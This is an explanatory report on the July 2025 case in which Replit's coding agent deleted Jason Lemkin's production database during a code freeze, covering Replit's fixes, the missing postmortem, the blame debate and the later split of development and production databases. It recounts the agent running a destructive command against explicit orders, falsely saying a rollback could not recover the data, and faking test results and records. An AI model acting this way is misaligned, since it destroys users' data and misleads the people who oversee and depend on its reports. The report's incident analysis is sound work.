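# Replit's response after its coding agent deleted a user's production database in July 2025

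## What happened in July 2025

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building on Replit's platform. Lemkin had ordered a halt to all changes. The agent then sent him messages wrongly stating that the data could not be recovered. He got the data back within days. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced safeguards.

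Most public information about the episode comes from Lemkin, who described it on X as it happened and posted screenshots of his chat with the agent. He saw some things for himself, such as an empty database and later a full one. Other details, including the number of lost records, come from text that the agent generated when he questioned it, and that text was wrong about data recovery. Replit confirmed little beyond the outline of events. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Lemkin posted neither his exact prompts nor the whole sequence of events.

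### Replit, its agent and Lemkin's experiment

Replit was founded in 2016 and runs a website where users can write, test and publish software from a browser. Its agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands and edit files and databases as well as write text. The agent builds an app from a description in ordinary language. Albergotti (2025), in *An AI coding company on how computers as we know it will*, reported that the agent's success had shifted the company's focus from software developers to people who know very little about coding. Building software by describing it and letting an AI write the code is called vibe coding. Replit's website advertised "the safest place for vibe coding", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

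Lemkin fitted the new audience. He founded SaaStr, a community for people who run and fund business software companies, and he invests through a venture fund of the same name in Palo Alto. He had co-founded a software company himself, but he did not write code. He wrote on SaaStr's site that he wanted to go from an idea to a commercial-grade app using only Replit, without a developer, and he gave himself a 50% chance of succeeding.

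The app was to use a database of business contacts. Lemkin's later descriptions of the app vary. SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production* describes it as an executive contact database that he had tried to turn into a full customer-management system, while SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* describes it as a matchmaking platform for founders and vice-presidents. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, two language models from Anthropic.

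A published app keeps its live data in a production database. Professional teams normally build and test on a separate development database, where mistakes do little harm. Lemkin's app used one database for both, which he did not realise at the time. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, by writing instructions to the agent.

### The first week

Lemkin identified dates by day number. TechTarget matches his Day 4 to 13 July and his Day 8 to 17 July, so Day 1 was 10 July. In *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue*, Rebholz (2025) used the posts on X to reach the same starting date.

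He was delighted in the first days. In SaaStr's *Vibe Coding Is the Future*, he described building a prototype that roughly imitated an existing product in a few hours, and compared pressing "Deploy" to a dopamine hit. He then started a second project, this time intending to sell the result. After two and a half days and $200, he estimated that it was 5 to 10 per cent complete.

According to Rebholz, Lemkin was spending about 80 per cent of his time on testing by 12 July. He cannot read code, so he clicked through the app and described the faults he found to the agent. On 13 July the app stopped working, and he repeatedly had to fix the same faults. The agent also added invented people to the database that day and overwrote it without asking. Things improved on 14 July, until Lemkin noticed more made-up data. On 15 July he began to isolate each day's changes to protect whatever already worked.

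The agent changed the app's data without permission on 13 July, several days before it deleted that data. Lemkin had already posted about the change by the time of the deletion.

Lemkin kept using Replit, and on Day 7, 16 July, he called it the most addictive app he had ever used and published his bill. Three and a half days into the project, he had run up $607.70 in charges beyond his $25-a-month plan, including more than $200 on the previous day alone. The charges came from heavy use of the agent's most expensive settings, which he said cost roughly a dollar a minute. He expected to spend about $8,000 that month. In *The brutal truth*, he later wrote that he "was spending" $8,000 a month, but in July that was a projection, and it was higher than his rate of spending implied, since $607.70 over three and a half days comes to about $5,200 over thirty.

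Also on Day 7, Lemkin found that the agent had filled in test results with fixed values instead of real data, and the agent then produced text describing its own conduct as "lazy and deceptive". On Day 8, 17 July, he complained that it had been covering up faults all day with fake data and reports. Even so, he ended the day in fairly good spirits. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* noted that he still liked the agent as a writer and for talking through ideas.

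### The deletion

Press accounts disagree about whether the deletion fell on Day 8 or Day 9. Gil's Gizmodo article, *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, put it on Day 8, while Tom's Hardware reported that Lemkin discovered it on Day 9. Both can be right, because Lemkin announced the loss in a post on Friday 18 July, his Day 9, and wrote that day that the deletion had happened "yesterday", which points to Thursday 17 July, Day 8. Other accounts fit this timing. Landymore, in *AI-Powered Coding Assistant Deletes Company Database, Says Restoring It Is Impossible*, placed Lemkin's first angry post about a missing database just over a day after his Day 7 post of 16 July, and Rebholz wrote that Lemkin worked past midnight and found the database empty in the small hours of 18 July.

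The deletion most likely happened on 17 July and was discovered later that night. It could also have happened in the first hours of 18 July, because the press accounts give no time for the command, and someone who works past midnight may well call the whole session "yesterday".

Lemkin had told the agent to freeze and was away when it deleted the database. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quoted the agent's first explanation after he came back, which was that the system had worked at his last login, but the database now appeared empty, so something must have cleared it in between. Lemkin posted that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database between sessions.

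The agent then changed its explanation. In the screenshots that heise online's *Artificial intelligence* described, it said it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. In a typical project of this kind, that command changes the database's structure to match the one defined in the app's code, and it can delete data in the process. The agent also acknowledged that a file of standing instructions, `replit.md`, required it to show every proposed change and to make none without explicit permission. When asked whether it had deleted the entire database during a freeze, it answered yes.

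The agent's confession has a gap that most of the coverage did not mention. If the database already looked empty before the agent ran the command, the command cannot have made it look empty. One possible explanation is that the agent's queries returned nothing although the records were still there, and the command then destroyed them. SaaStr gives a similar account, in which the agent saw empty query results and executed destructive commands against live data. Another possibility is that an earlier action emptied the database and the agent identified the wrong step. The screenshots cannot settle which happened, because they show a chat and not a log of what ran when. Masad later confirmed that the agent had deleted the data, but the only evidence of which command it used, and why, is the agent's own statements.

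The widely reported figures for the loss, records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, also first appeared in the agent's answers to Lemkin. SaaStr repeated them in its account, which lends them some support because Lemkin's side knew roughly what the database had held. Masad's post gave no count.

Lemkin had been using Replit for about a week before the deletion, although the agent's messages described the destruction of "months of work" and 80 Level reported that he had spent months on the database. SaaStr's account gives nine days and more than 100 hours of vibe coding, which is best understood as the time he had put in up to that point. heise online reported those hours as time that the deletion cost him, which is harder to reconcile with the recovery of the data. The *LIVE Complete Guide*, Lemkin's retelling from later in the year, describes a month of work on the project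 before the deletion. It also presents as the agent's "exact message" a wording that differs from the one in heise online's report. Where the July posts and the later retellings differ, the July posts are the better source.

### Recovery and Replit's first reply

The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. He tried one anyway, and it restored the data. "Despite Replit itself telling me rolling back wouldn't work here — it did", he wrote in a post that Landymore quoted. The date of the rollback is uncertain, but Nolan (2025) reported the recovery in Fortune on 23 July, in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*.

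Reports differ over who restored the data. Nolan wrote that Lemkin recovered it manually, and Gil wrote that he retrieved it himself. The Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces a Fast Company passage that credits Replit. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reported that Replit had confirmed that the data had been restored from backup. These accounts probably describe the same operation, in which Lemkin started a rollback that used a copy saved by Replit's platform. Replit's staff may have helped, since Masad offered Lemkin help, but Lemkin's first-person post is the most direct evidence, and in it he described restoring the data himself.

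Several published accounts still wrongly describe the data loss as permanent. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss". The entry is dated 19 July, the day before Replit replied publicly, and the OECD labels its summary as AI-generated. CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project Amid Data Wipe* describes the agent as "irrevocably deleting" all of the user's work. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* states that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, but a few lines later reports Masad's statement that the company had backups. The error most likely came from the agent's own false statement, which Lemkin had posted before he learned it was false.

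Masad replied on X on Sunday 20 July. (Gil gave the day as Monday, but the post is dated Sunday.) He acknowledged that the agent had deleted data from the production database, confirming Lemkin's central allegation. He also announced safeguards, offered a refund and promised a postmortem, a written account of the failure's timeline, causes, effects and remedies.

Lemkin replied the same day, "Mega improvements - love it!" Two days later he warned that anyone using AI agents must know exactly what data the agents can touch, "because they will touch it". He also wrote that he felt no loyalty to Replit as a company, but he planned to keep using the app. When he discovered the loss, he had posted that he would never trust Replit again, and Tom's Hardware had reported that he would not trust it with any further projects. A little over three months after he started, he had nine apps in production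 on Replit, by his count on SaaStr's site.

### What kind of app it was

The agent deleted a database, but some headlines said it had deleted a "codebase", which would mean the app's program rather than its data. Gil's headline did so, although the article beneath it described a database, and NDTV also wrote of a "code base". The word may have spread through a quotation. Dhaka Stream, in a report that drew on PCMag, quoted the agent as confessing to deleting "the entire codebase", but according to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin had asked the agent about "our entire database". Lemkin's announcement of 18 July and Masad's reply also refer to a database. The program survived, and Lemkin later wrote that its core functions worked.

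Lemkin's statements suggest that nobody was using the app, although words like "live" and "production" give the impression of a business whose customers were cut off from its service. heise online reported him as saying that the deleted data was real but that the app was a demo. In *The brutal truth*, after he had put three other apps into production, he wrote that this one "still hasn't shipped". The Stack described "production" as a rather grand term for a quickly made pet project. However, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, lists "end users of the SaaStr database" among those harmed.

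Lemkin's later accounts call for some caution because he has a reason to make the damage sound small. He became a heavy user of Replit, and the company's engineers were due to teach classes at SaaStr's 2026 conference. But he made the demo remark at the time of the incident, and admitting that his most famous project never launched is unflattering to him. He also volunteered that the app's login system had broken and leaked data, separately from the deletion, but he did not say whose data it was or who saw it. On the available evidence, the app's database held real records about real people, but no customers depended on the app. The person the deletion harmed was Lemkin, who believed for a time that the records were permanently lost.

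## What Replit admitted, promised and left out

Replit's main public statement about the deletion was Masad's post on X on 20 July 2025. In it he admitted that the agent had deleted data from a production database, named two weaknesses in Replit's product, listed fixes and promised an investigation. Replit later released several of the fixes. No published result of the investigation has turned up.

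### Masad's post, item by item

Masad admitted in a post that the "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database". "In development" means that the agent was helping to build the app, so Masad was conceding that building work could destroy live data. He called this unacceptable, wrote that it "should never be possible", and did not suggest that Lemkin had misused the product. NDTV and Tom's Hardware both called the post an apology, though the passages they quoted do not contain the word "sorry".

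The first fix on the list was dev/prod separation, which gives an app one database for building and another for live data. Masad wrote that staff had worked over the weekend and had started to roll it out "to prevent this categorically", a strong claim that implies a mistaken agent would have no way to reach live data. HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode* reported that the separate databases arrived on Monday 21 July. Few companies could design, build and test such a change in three days, so Replit had probably begun the work before Lemkin lost his data.

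Replit had apparently already given some thought to destructive agents. Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, describes an undated Replit post on safe vibe coding, which announced that the company was confining the agent at the operating-system level so that it could not accidentally delete key files. The same post introduced security scans, which Replit (2025) listed as new in its changelog of 16 May, so the post probably dates from that spring. Protecting an app's files does not by itself protect its database, and Masad did not explain why live data had lacked a similar barrier.

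He added that staging environments were "in the works" but gave no date. A staging environment is a full copy of an app where a team runs its last tests before a release.

Masad also wrote, "Thankfully, we have backups," and described a one-click restore of the whole project for when the agent makes a mistake. He was describing, in the present tense, a feature Replit already had, though Fortune (2025) and SFist both listed improved rollback among the new measures. The Stack quoted Replit's quick-start guide, which told users that a rollback reversed database changes as well as code edits.

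Lemkin had recovered his data with the rollback feature two days before Masad's public reply. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces a post dated 18 July, the day he announced the loss, in which he reported that the rollback had worked. Most of the coverage dated the recovery less precisely.

Masad also disclosed that the agent had been working without "the proper internal docs", and wrote that a fix already on its way to users would force it to search Replit's documentation. This was evidently meant to explain why the agent had told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Missing documentation can explain why the agent lacked information about the feature, but not why it gave a confident answer anyway. It also doesn't explain the invented people and faked test results that Lemkin had complained about all week, which Masad's post did not address. Leo's Lightbulbs, a newsletter,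 reported that a Replit spokesperson later blamed "hallucinations", the usual name for false statements that language models generate. That explanation would cover more, but a passing line in a newsletter is weak evidence for it.

Masad wrote that Replit had heard the "pain loud and clear" about the code freeze and was working on a planning or chat-only mode, in which users could discuss a project with the agent without putting its code at risk. The user has to choose this mode, so the promise was narrower than Tom's Hardware took it to be when it wrote that a freeze order would from then on "actually stick". In his SaaStr article on the new measures, Lemkin welcomed the mode but wrote that it "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes". Replit later released it as Plan mode.

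At the end of the post, according to LatestLY, Masad wrote that he had contacted Lemkin on Friday morning to offer help, so Replit's chief executive knew of the problem within hours of Lemkin's announcement. He promised a refund, without naming a sum, and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened and how we can better respond". He wrote that safety was now "Top priority".

### What Replit said afterwards

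The most informative thing Replit published next was its announcement of new databases. In the post's opening words, reproduced by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Replit wrote that "until now" its apps had used a single database. The shared database was therefore how Replit built apps, not a mistake in Lemkin's set-up, and other customers who kept live data in a Replit database had been running the same risk.

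The announcement also qualified Masad's word "categorically", because the feature was in beta and at first covered only new apps, according to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*. Replit planned to extend it to everyone. An app already live on 21 July therefore kept its single database for the time being, and its owner still had to rely on the agent not to damage it. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* presented the launch as a response to the backlash over Lemkin's case.

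A second Replit post, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, dealt with that case by name. Plushcap's summary of the post lists four measures: checkpoints and rollback, the separated databases, the agent's better use of documentation, and the chat-only mode, which Replit was still planning. Staging environments are no longer listed. The summary presents rollback as new, although the quick-start guide that The Stack quoted in July had already described it. Replit may have improved the feature in the meantime, as Lemkin believed, but the summary gives no details. Its only statement about the deletion is that data "was accidentally deleted from a production database".

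Masad also gave an interview to the business magazine Fast Company, which published it within about a week of the deletion as *Replit CEO: What really happened when AI agent wiped Jason Lemkin's database*. The title suggests roughly what a postmortem would provide. In the article's opening, which *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces, Fast Company's writer judged that the incident was "not a catastrophic software failure" and that the lesson was partly about users, who might "overestimate or misunderstand" what coding agents can do. Masad's own post on X had put the fault in the product.

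By the summer of 2026, attention to the deletion had faded. Five months after investors valued Replit at $9 billion, Casey Newton interviewed Masad for Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*. The long excerpt Newton published doesn't mention the deletion, but in it Masad responds to general worries about software built by non-programmers. He recalled that engineers had attacked him for telling people not to learn to code, and had warned that users would get into trouble with insecure apps. He replied that "any problem AI could create, AI could solve", for instance with an agent dedicated to security.

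The 2025 deletion does not fit that view well. The fix that Masad himself had called categorical was a second database, which involved no additional AI and which professional teams had been using for decades.

### The postmortem that did not appear

Replit may have written a postmortem for its staff or given one to Lemkin privately, but there is no public record of either. The company had published such reports before. Plushcap's list of Replit's blog posts includes an incident update from 21 December 2023 about a failure on 12 December that made some customers' stored secrets and websites unavailable.

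By the standards of the field, the incident called for a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from its handbook on keeping large computer systems running, lists "data loss of any kind" among the usual reasons for writing one and says that anyone with a stake in an incident can ask for one. O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem* shows the usual form with an invented 66-minute outage of a search engine for Shakespeare's works. It has separate entries for impact, root causes, trigger, resolution and detection, followed by a list of tasks, each with a named owner.

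The table compares those parts with what Masad's post and Replit's two blog posts are known to have disclosed. It excludes press interviews and anything that came only from Lemkin or the agent's chat.

| Part of a postmortem | What Replit disclosed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeline | Masad contacted Lemkin on the Friday morning; no time for the deletion or the recovery | Missing |
| Trigger | Nothing about the command that ran, or what led to it | Missing |
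| Root cause | Apps kept test data and live data in one database; the agent lacked internal documentation | Partly disclosed |
| Impact | The agent deleted production data; no count of records, and nothing about other customers | Partly disclosed |
| Detection | "We saw Jason's post"; nothing about Replit's own monitoring | Partly disclosed |
| Recovery | Backups existed and could restore a whole project; no account of who restored what | Partly disclosed |
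| Remedies | Separation, staging, documentation search and a planning mode; no owners and almost no dates | Partly disclosed |
| Underlying model | Nothing | Missing |

The most serious gap in Replit's account is what triggered the deletion, and it is probably also the easiest to fill. The agent's messages to Lemkin remain the only evidence of which command it ran. The agent was working on Replit's platform, so Replit was in a far better position than Lemkin to find out which commands had run and when. Publishing a few timestamped log lines might have settled the question.

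Replit did not say which of the two Anthropic models behind Lemkin's agent was running when the data disappeared, or what standing instructions it had given the model. Outsiders cannot tell whether the fault lay mainly in the model or in the tools and permissions Replit had built around it. The difference mattered to other companies that had built agents on the same model, because they had more reason to worry if the model was mainly at fault.

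Replit apps in general had used a single database, so an agent could have emptied other customers' databases too. Replit has not said whether this happened. Lemkin had a large audience on X and was posting every day, so the chief executive heard about his loss by the next morning. A hobbyist with the same problem might have reached only the support desk, or might have believed the agent and given up on the data.

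Replit may also have failed to detect the deletion itself. Masad said "We saw Jason's post", and he would have had good reason to mention Replit's own monitoring if it had caught the deletion first. Google counts it as a monitoring failure when people have to discover an incident manually, and considers that alone enough reason for a postmortem.

Masad does well on speed, having replied in public after two days. In another chapter called *Postmortem Culture*, from a second book, Google praises a postmortem that engineers circulated within a week and criticises one that took four months, because people who are left waiting "fill the gap with the products of their imagination". Google also asks that each remedy have an owner, a priority and an end state that somebody can check. Separate databases have such an end state, since a customer can see whether there are two, but a remedy described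 only as "in the works" does not.

Without an official account, the public records of the case depend on journalism. The AI Incident Database lists it as Incident 1152, cites five press reports, and uses the word "reportedly" in almost every sentence of its summary. It names Replit as both the developer and the deployer of the system and does not list Anthropic among the related entities. The OECD's entry is weaker because it classifies the case as an "incident" (harm that has happened) rather than a "hazard" (harm that might happen) on the basis of permanent data loss, which never took place. The case would probably still qualify as an incident, since the agent did delete real records. Neither entry includes any findings from Replit's own investigation.

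### How GitLab explained a similar deletion

In 2017 a person at GitLab, which hosts software projects for programmers, made much the same mistake. The day after the accident, GitLab (2017) admitted in a notice that it had lost six hours of data and promised an explanation within a few days. It published *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) on 10 February.

An outsider can follow the whole accident from GitLab's account. GitLab had a primary database that served the website and a secondary one in case the primary failed. Heavy load broke the copying from one to the other. At about 23:30 on 31 January, an engineer trying to restart the copying meant to clear the secondary but ran the command on the primary. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but about 300 gigabytes of data were already gone.

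GitLab's staff then discovered that they had no usable regular backups. The backup program was an older version than the database, so it had been failing with an error every time it ran. It emailed warnings, but the mail server rejected them. GitLab recovered using a snapshot that an engineer had taken about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Restoring from it took around 18 hours. GitLab estimated the permanent loss at 5,000 or more projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts.

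GitLab looked for the causes using the "five whys", a method in which investigators repeatedly ask why each cause occurred. It traced the outage from the engineer's mistake to a manual procedure that nobody had documented properly, then to the surge in load, and finally to a troll who had reported a GitLab employee for abuse, which caused the system to start deleting that employee's data. It traced the backup failures to the fact that nobody had been responsible for testing the backups. GitLab then listed fifteen remedies and gave issue tracker numbers for thirteen of them. Its chief executive apologised personally.

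In its public statements, Replit explained that an agent deleted Lemkin's records while working on the app, and that it could reach them because the app had a single database. Replit did not explain why the agent ran a destructive command after repeated orders to change nothing, why no step between the agent and the database required a person's approval, or why it had let customers publish apps on a shared database. The last question concerns the company's priorities and would have been the most uncomfortable for Replit to answer in a good postmortem.

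GitLab has since told staff, in the template in its *Incident review for 2022-11-30*, that a root cause can "never be a person". Extending this rule to AI agents would be sensible, because "the agent panicked", like "the engineer was careless", may describe the last step in an incident but doesn't identify anything to fix.

Some of this comparison is unfair to Replit. GitLab's accident took down its website for everyone and permanently destroyed data, whereas Replit's agent is known to have emptied one customer's database, and the data was recovered. Companies seldom publish long accounts of incidents that affected a single customer.

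Replit also moved faster on prevention. GitLab decided to improve recovery and make it clearer to engineers which machine they were using, rather than block dangerous commands. It reasoned that data can disappear in many ways, and that people should be able to make mistakes and recover from them easily. That policy is reasonable for a small group of skilled employees, but it would have been a poor one for an agent that had just overridden a written order, so Replit was right to begin with prevention.

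None of that excuses the missing document, because Masad had publicly promised it and Replit's other customers were using the design whose flaw led to the deletion.

### The argument over blame

Lemkin blamed Replit, at least at first. He asked on X how "anyone on planet earth" could "use it in production" if it ignored orders and deleted the database. In another post, which LatestLY reproduces, he recalled that the first rule his chief technology officer taught him was never to touch the production database. He asked whether it was acceptable that there were no guardrails against deleting one.

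He knew the rule, but he did not know that his own app had broken it from the start. In his SaaStr article, under the words "Our fault?", he admitted that it had never occurred to his side that the preview version and the app's database could be sharing the same data. He did not answer the question. He conceded nothing about the freeze, saying that he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters and that enforcing a freeze had been "simply impossible" on Replit.

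Lemkin's critics thought he should have read the manual. The Stack quoted the passage on rollback from Replit's guide and suggested that Lemkin had been too ready to believe a language model's claim that his data was gone. It called the affair a "social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup". *Failure to RTFM Leads to Viral Integrity Vibe Breach by Replit* (RTFM is a rude abbreviation for "read the manual"), a post on the blog flyingpenguin, makes the same criticism more scornfully, comparing Lemkin to a man who holds down the trigger of an automatic weapon and then complains about the result. Most of the post's substance is quoted from The Stack, so the two amount to one argument.

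The critics are right that a user who had read the guide would have known to try a rollback at once and been spared a bad few hours, but he would still have lost the database. The guide was also less clear about recovery than the critics claimed. The passage ends with a statement that a rollback "affects your entire development environment", so someone who assumed, as Lemkin did, that live data was kept somewhere else could easily have concluded that a rollback would not restore it. Masad also admitted that Replit had not given its own agent the documentation that the critics expected a customer to have studied.

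Albergotti reported that Replit had turned from professional programmers to beginners, and Semafor ran a January 2025 interview with Masad under a headline to the effect that the company no longer cared about professionals. A professional would probably have asked where the live data was kept before putting any in. A company that sells to people who do not know to ask that takes on the duty of choosing a safe place for their data.

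The specialists TechTarget consulted mostly blamed neither party. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the health technology company Veradigm, called unreliable agents a problem "across all models and companies". Torsten Volk, an analyst at Enterprise Strategy Group, thought such risks were hard to avoid for anyone who gives up understanding for speed. Andrew Cornwall of Forrester came closest to holding the customer partly responsible, arguing that nobody should rely on AI guardrails alone and that organisations should apply the controls professional developers already use. That advice makes sense for a firm that employs developers, but Lemkin was testing whether he could do without them, and Replit's marketing had encouraged him to think he could.

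Most of the blame for the deletion belongs with Replit, and Masad came close to accepting it in his post. The better criticism of Lemkin is that he kept giving the agent written orders for several days after it overwrote his data on 13 July, while it still had access to real records.

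## How the agent could reach live data, and how Replit separated the databases

Replit's apps kept test and live data in one database, so Lemkin's agent worked on his records with the same login and permissions as the app.

### One database and one address

A program connects to its database using a connection string, a line of text that contains the database's network address, a user name and a password. Anyone who has the string can log in. Replit stores it under the name `DATABASE_URL`, where every program in a project can read it. The app's code reads `DATABASE_URL` and connects to whichever database the string identifies.

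Neon, an outside company that hosts the widely used database program PostgreSQL, ran the databases. According to Neon's *Looking at How Replit Agent Handles Databases*, Replit's agent created them itself. In May 2025, Replit added a guided way to ask the agent for a database, so that users could concentrate on features and leave the details to the agent (Replit, 2025). A beginner could have a database of customers' data without ever seeing its address.

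Publishing an app did not create a second database. In the forum thread *Easy hosting options that are not Replit?*, users found that the editor's stored settings and the published app's settings were linked by default, and that an owner could unlink them and give the published app a different value. One user couldn't find the control and learned that it existed only for new deployments. Most owners had no reason to look for it, so the published app and the editor kept using the same database address.

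In another thread, *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a user described discovering by accident that the test and live versions of their app shared one database. The user had published the app and gone back to the editor to improve it. When someone signed up in the test version, the new account appeared among the live app's records.

The agent told Lemkin it had run `npm run db:push`, a command that normally alters whichever database the project's address points to. Programmers often use it early in a project, when the worst likely result is losing some sample records. In Lemkin's project, the address pointed to the database that held his contact records. The agent had no other database to run the command on, unlike the GitLab engineer who in 2017 had two databases and ran a command on the wrong one.

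The shared database made changes simpler, as Thom acknowledges in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. If the agent adds a column to a shared database, the live app has that column at once. With two databases, somebody has to repeat every structural change on the second one, in the right order and at the same time as the new code goes live. Replit's new customers could hardly do that by hand. The single database spared them this work but exposed their live data to the agent's mistakes.

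### Replit knew about the problem

Users were asking on Replit's forum for separate databases by January 2025. By early April, one had written that it was frightening to have the agent change the database directly. According to the thread about the stray sign-up, an owner could work around the problem by dividing the one database into two named areas, or by opening a separate account with Neon and pointing the published app there. Another user who tried to follow this advice reported that the agent had trouble setting it up. Neither workaround helped anyone who, like Lemkin, did not know that the databases were shared.

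Replit announced a remedy two months before the deletion. Its post on safe vibe coding included "dev/prod separation for databases", according to Plushcap's summary. The summary is undated, but Plushcap's list of Replit's posts includes one of the same length (1,780 words), titled "Replit: The Safest Place for Vibe Coding" and dated 15 May 2025. The agent most likely deleted Lemkin's data on 17 July.

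Customers did not get separate databases in May. Replit's list of that week's releases includes security scans, previews of earlier versions and several tools for large companies, but not this feature. The wording of the July announcement shows that customers still did not have it by then. Replit was therefore advertising itself as the safest place for vibe coding before it had released one of the protections announced under that slogan.

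By early July Replit was testing a split between development and production databases. In the forum thread *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, the maker of an online basketball game described "walking on eggshells" with every update, because a bug could ruin players' progress. Someone replied that Vic Kim of Replit was testing the split and that users could ask her for access. The reply is undated, but it links to a post of hers on X. The number in that post's address encodes the time of posting, which was 2 July, eight days before Lemkin started his experiment.

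So the separation that Masad announced on 20 July already existed in a test version. He did not mention the announcement in May.

Replit can reasonably say that it had spotted the danger and was fixing it carefully. Moving live databases is risky, and nine weeks is not long for a change that affects every customer. But how little the company told users in the meantime is harder to defend. They found out about the shared database from stray records and from each other, when Replit could easily have added a warning to the publishing screen.

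### From a few weeks to most of a year

According to AI Pulse Trends' *A Safer Way to Vibe Code* (2025), an anonymous blog post that restates Replit's announcement of 21 July, the beta automatically created a development database for each new app. When the owner first published the app, a checkbox that was on by default created a production database. Digital Watch reported that the production database started out clean. Replit also planned to extend the separation to secrets (stored passwords and keys), logins and stored files.

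For existing apps, Replit had only promised a migration. According to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), it would be automatic and require no action from users. AI Pulse Trends, an anonymous blog, adds that it would happen over the next few weeks. The blog is a weak source for a deadline, but its post otherwise follows Replit's announcement closely, and no better record of the timing has turned up.

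Some owners first noticed a new label. In *Development Database?*, a user reported that the panel for a live app's data was now headed "Development Database", although it held real customers' records and no other database was available. Another user explained that only the display had changed so far. For a while, this was worse than no label, because people expect to be able to experiment on a development database.

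Replit lets users copy a project, which it calls remixing or forking, and many people did this so they could experiment safely. But the copy kept the original's database address, so both apps used the same database. A user pointed out in *Remix an app uses the same database on new app* that the copy's database panel looked empty, so nothing on the screen showed the shared connection. Users in *Databases Available but not visible* described the same behaviour.

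The user jpascucci2 gives the fullest account in *Change Management on Deployed Apps*. This user had an accounting app with a fair number of beta testers and made a remix to keep new work away from them, but changes made in the remix appeared in the original app's database. When the user tried to follow a guide to setting up separate databases at Neon, the agent deleted the existing database, which was recovered with a rollback. A more experienced user replied that Replit was handling the rollout badly by releasing tools without explaining why or how to use them.

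The beta continued into the autumn. In *Database not showing*, a thread that seems to date from late 2025, a user believed that only Replit's support staff could create a production database. In *How to get PRODUCTION database?*, which was active in January 2026, the owner of an app from July 2025 still had only a development database on Replit. Another user told the owner about a checkbox in the publishing settings. The owner had kept live data in a separate Neon account, so Replit may have had nothing to migrate, but nobody in the thread seemed to expect an automatic migration.

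Replit made the bigger change on 4 December 2025, when it began hosting all new development databases on its own system, called Helium, according to Replit's *Development and production databases*. When the owner of a Helium app publishes it, Replit automatically creates a production database if the development database contains data. A remix gets its own copy of the development database.

Replit moves older development databases from Neon to Helium when the owner opens the app in the editor. This timing is sensible because an app that nobody opens has no agent working on it. The move can take from a few minutes to a few hours. If something goes wrong, Replit keeps the old database in use for that session and tries again the next time the owner opens the app.

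Until an app moved off Neon, its owner had to separate the databases. Replit's *Create production database when publishing* tells these owners to open the publishing settings and turn on "Create production database". Owners who relied on the promise that no action was needed could easily have left it off.

The last known deadline was 8 June 2026, when Replit shut down the old databases that original apps and their copies had been sharing. The shutdown affected published apps remixed before 9 January 2026 from an app with a database. Their owners had to move the data themselves, and Replit warned that those who did not might lose it permanently. If the right data was already in the app's own development database, the owner only had to republish with two settings turned on. Otherwise the owner had to find the old database's address, export the data from the command line, delete the address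 from the app's settings, import the data from the command line and then republish.

Moving the data is a lot to ask of people who chose Replit because they cannot code, and some owners probably asked the agent to do it for them. The import command deletes and recreates any tables that match the exported ones, and the final step overwrites any data already in the production database.

The table shows how long an existing app could stay exposed, counting from the announcement of 21 July 2025.

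| Type of app | What separated its live data from the agent's work | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New app, published with the default settings | The checkbox at first publication | None |
| Existing app whose owner found the setting | Republishing with a production database | Up to the owner |
| Existing app whose owner took no action | Probably the move to Helium | 19 weeks or more |
| Remix that shared the original's database | The owner's own transfer, or the shutdown of 8 June 2026 | Up to 46 weeks |

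The 19-week figure is correct only if Replit did not start moving old databases to Helium before it used Helium for new ones. Replit may also have separated the databases of some existing apps earlier without any public record. But its instructions for Neon apps and the forum threads suggest that there was no general automatic migration in the summer of 2025. Replit kept the promise months late for many apps and broke it for the remixes, whose owners had to do the work themselves or risk losing their data.

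### How the separation works now

In late 2026, every Replit app has a development database from the start and gets a production database when its owner publishes it. Both databases still use the name `DATABASE_URL`, but it now points to the development database in the editor, the command window and the agent's sessions, and to the production database in the published app. The same code runs in both places without changes.

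If an agent ran `npm run db:push` today against a user's orders, the command would use `DATABASE_URL` to connect to the development database and would damage the data there. The agent would have disobeyed just as badly as in July 2025, but the live app would keep its records.

The agent can still look at live data, which is useful when a fault appears only in the published app. It uses a read replica, a copy of the production database that Replit keeps up to date and that the agent can read but not change. The newest records can take a moment to appear there. Any command to delete data from the replica fails, so the protection does not depend on the agent following instructions. That comes close to what Masad meant when he promised to prevent such deletions "categorically". The replica does not protect privacy, because the agent can still read real customers' details.

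Only the user can edit production records directly. The database panel opens them in read-only mode, and the user has to turn on "Enable Editing" before changing anything. The agent can still affect the live database's structure indirectly, because Replit applies structural changes from the development database when the user publishes the app.

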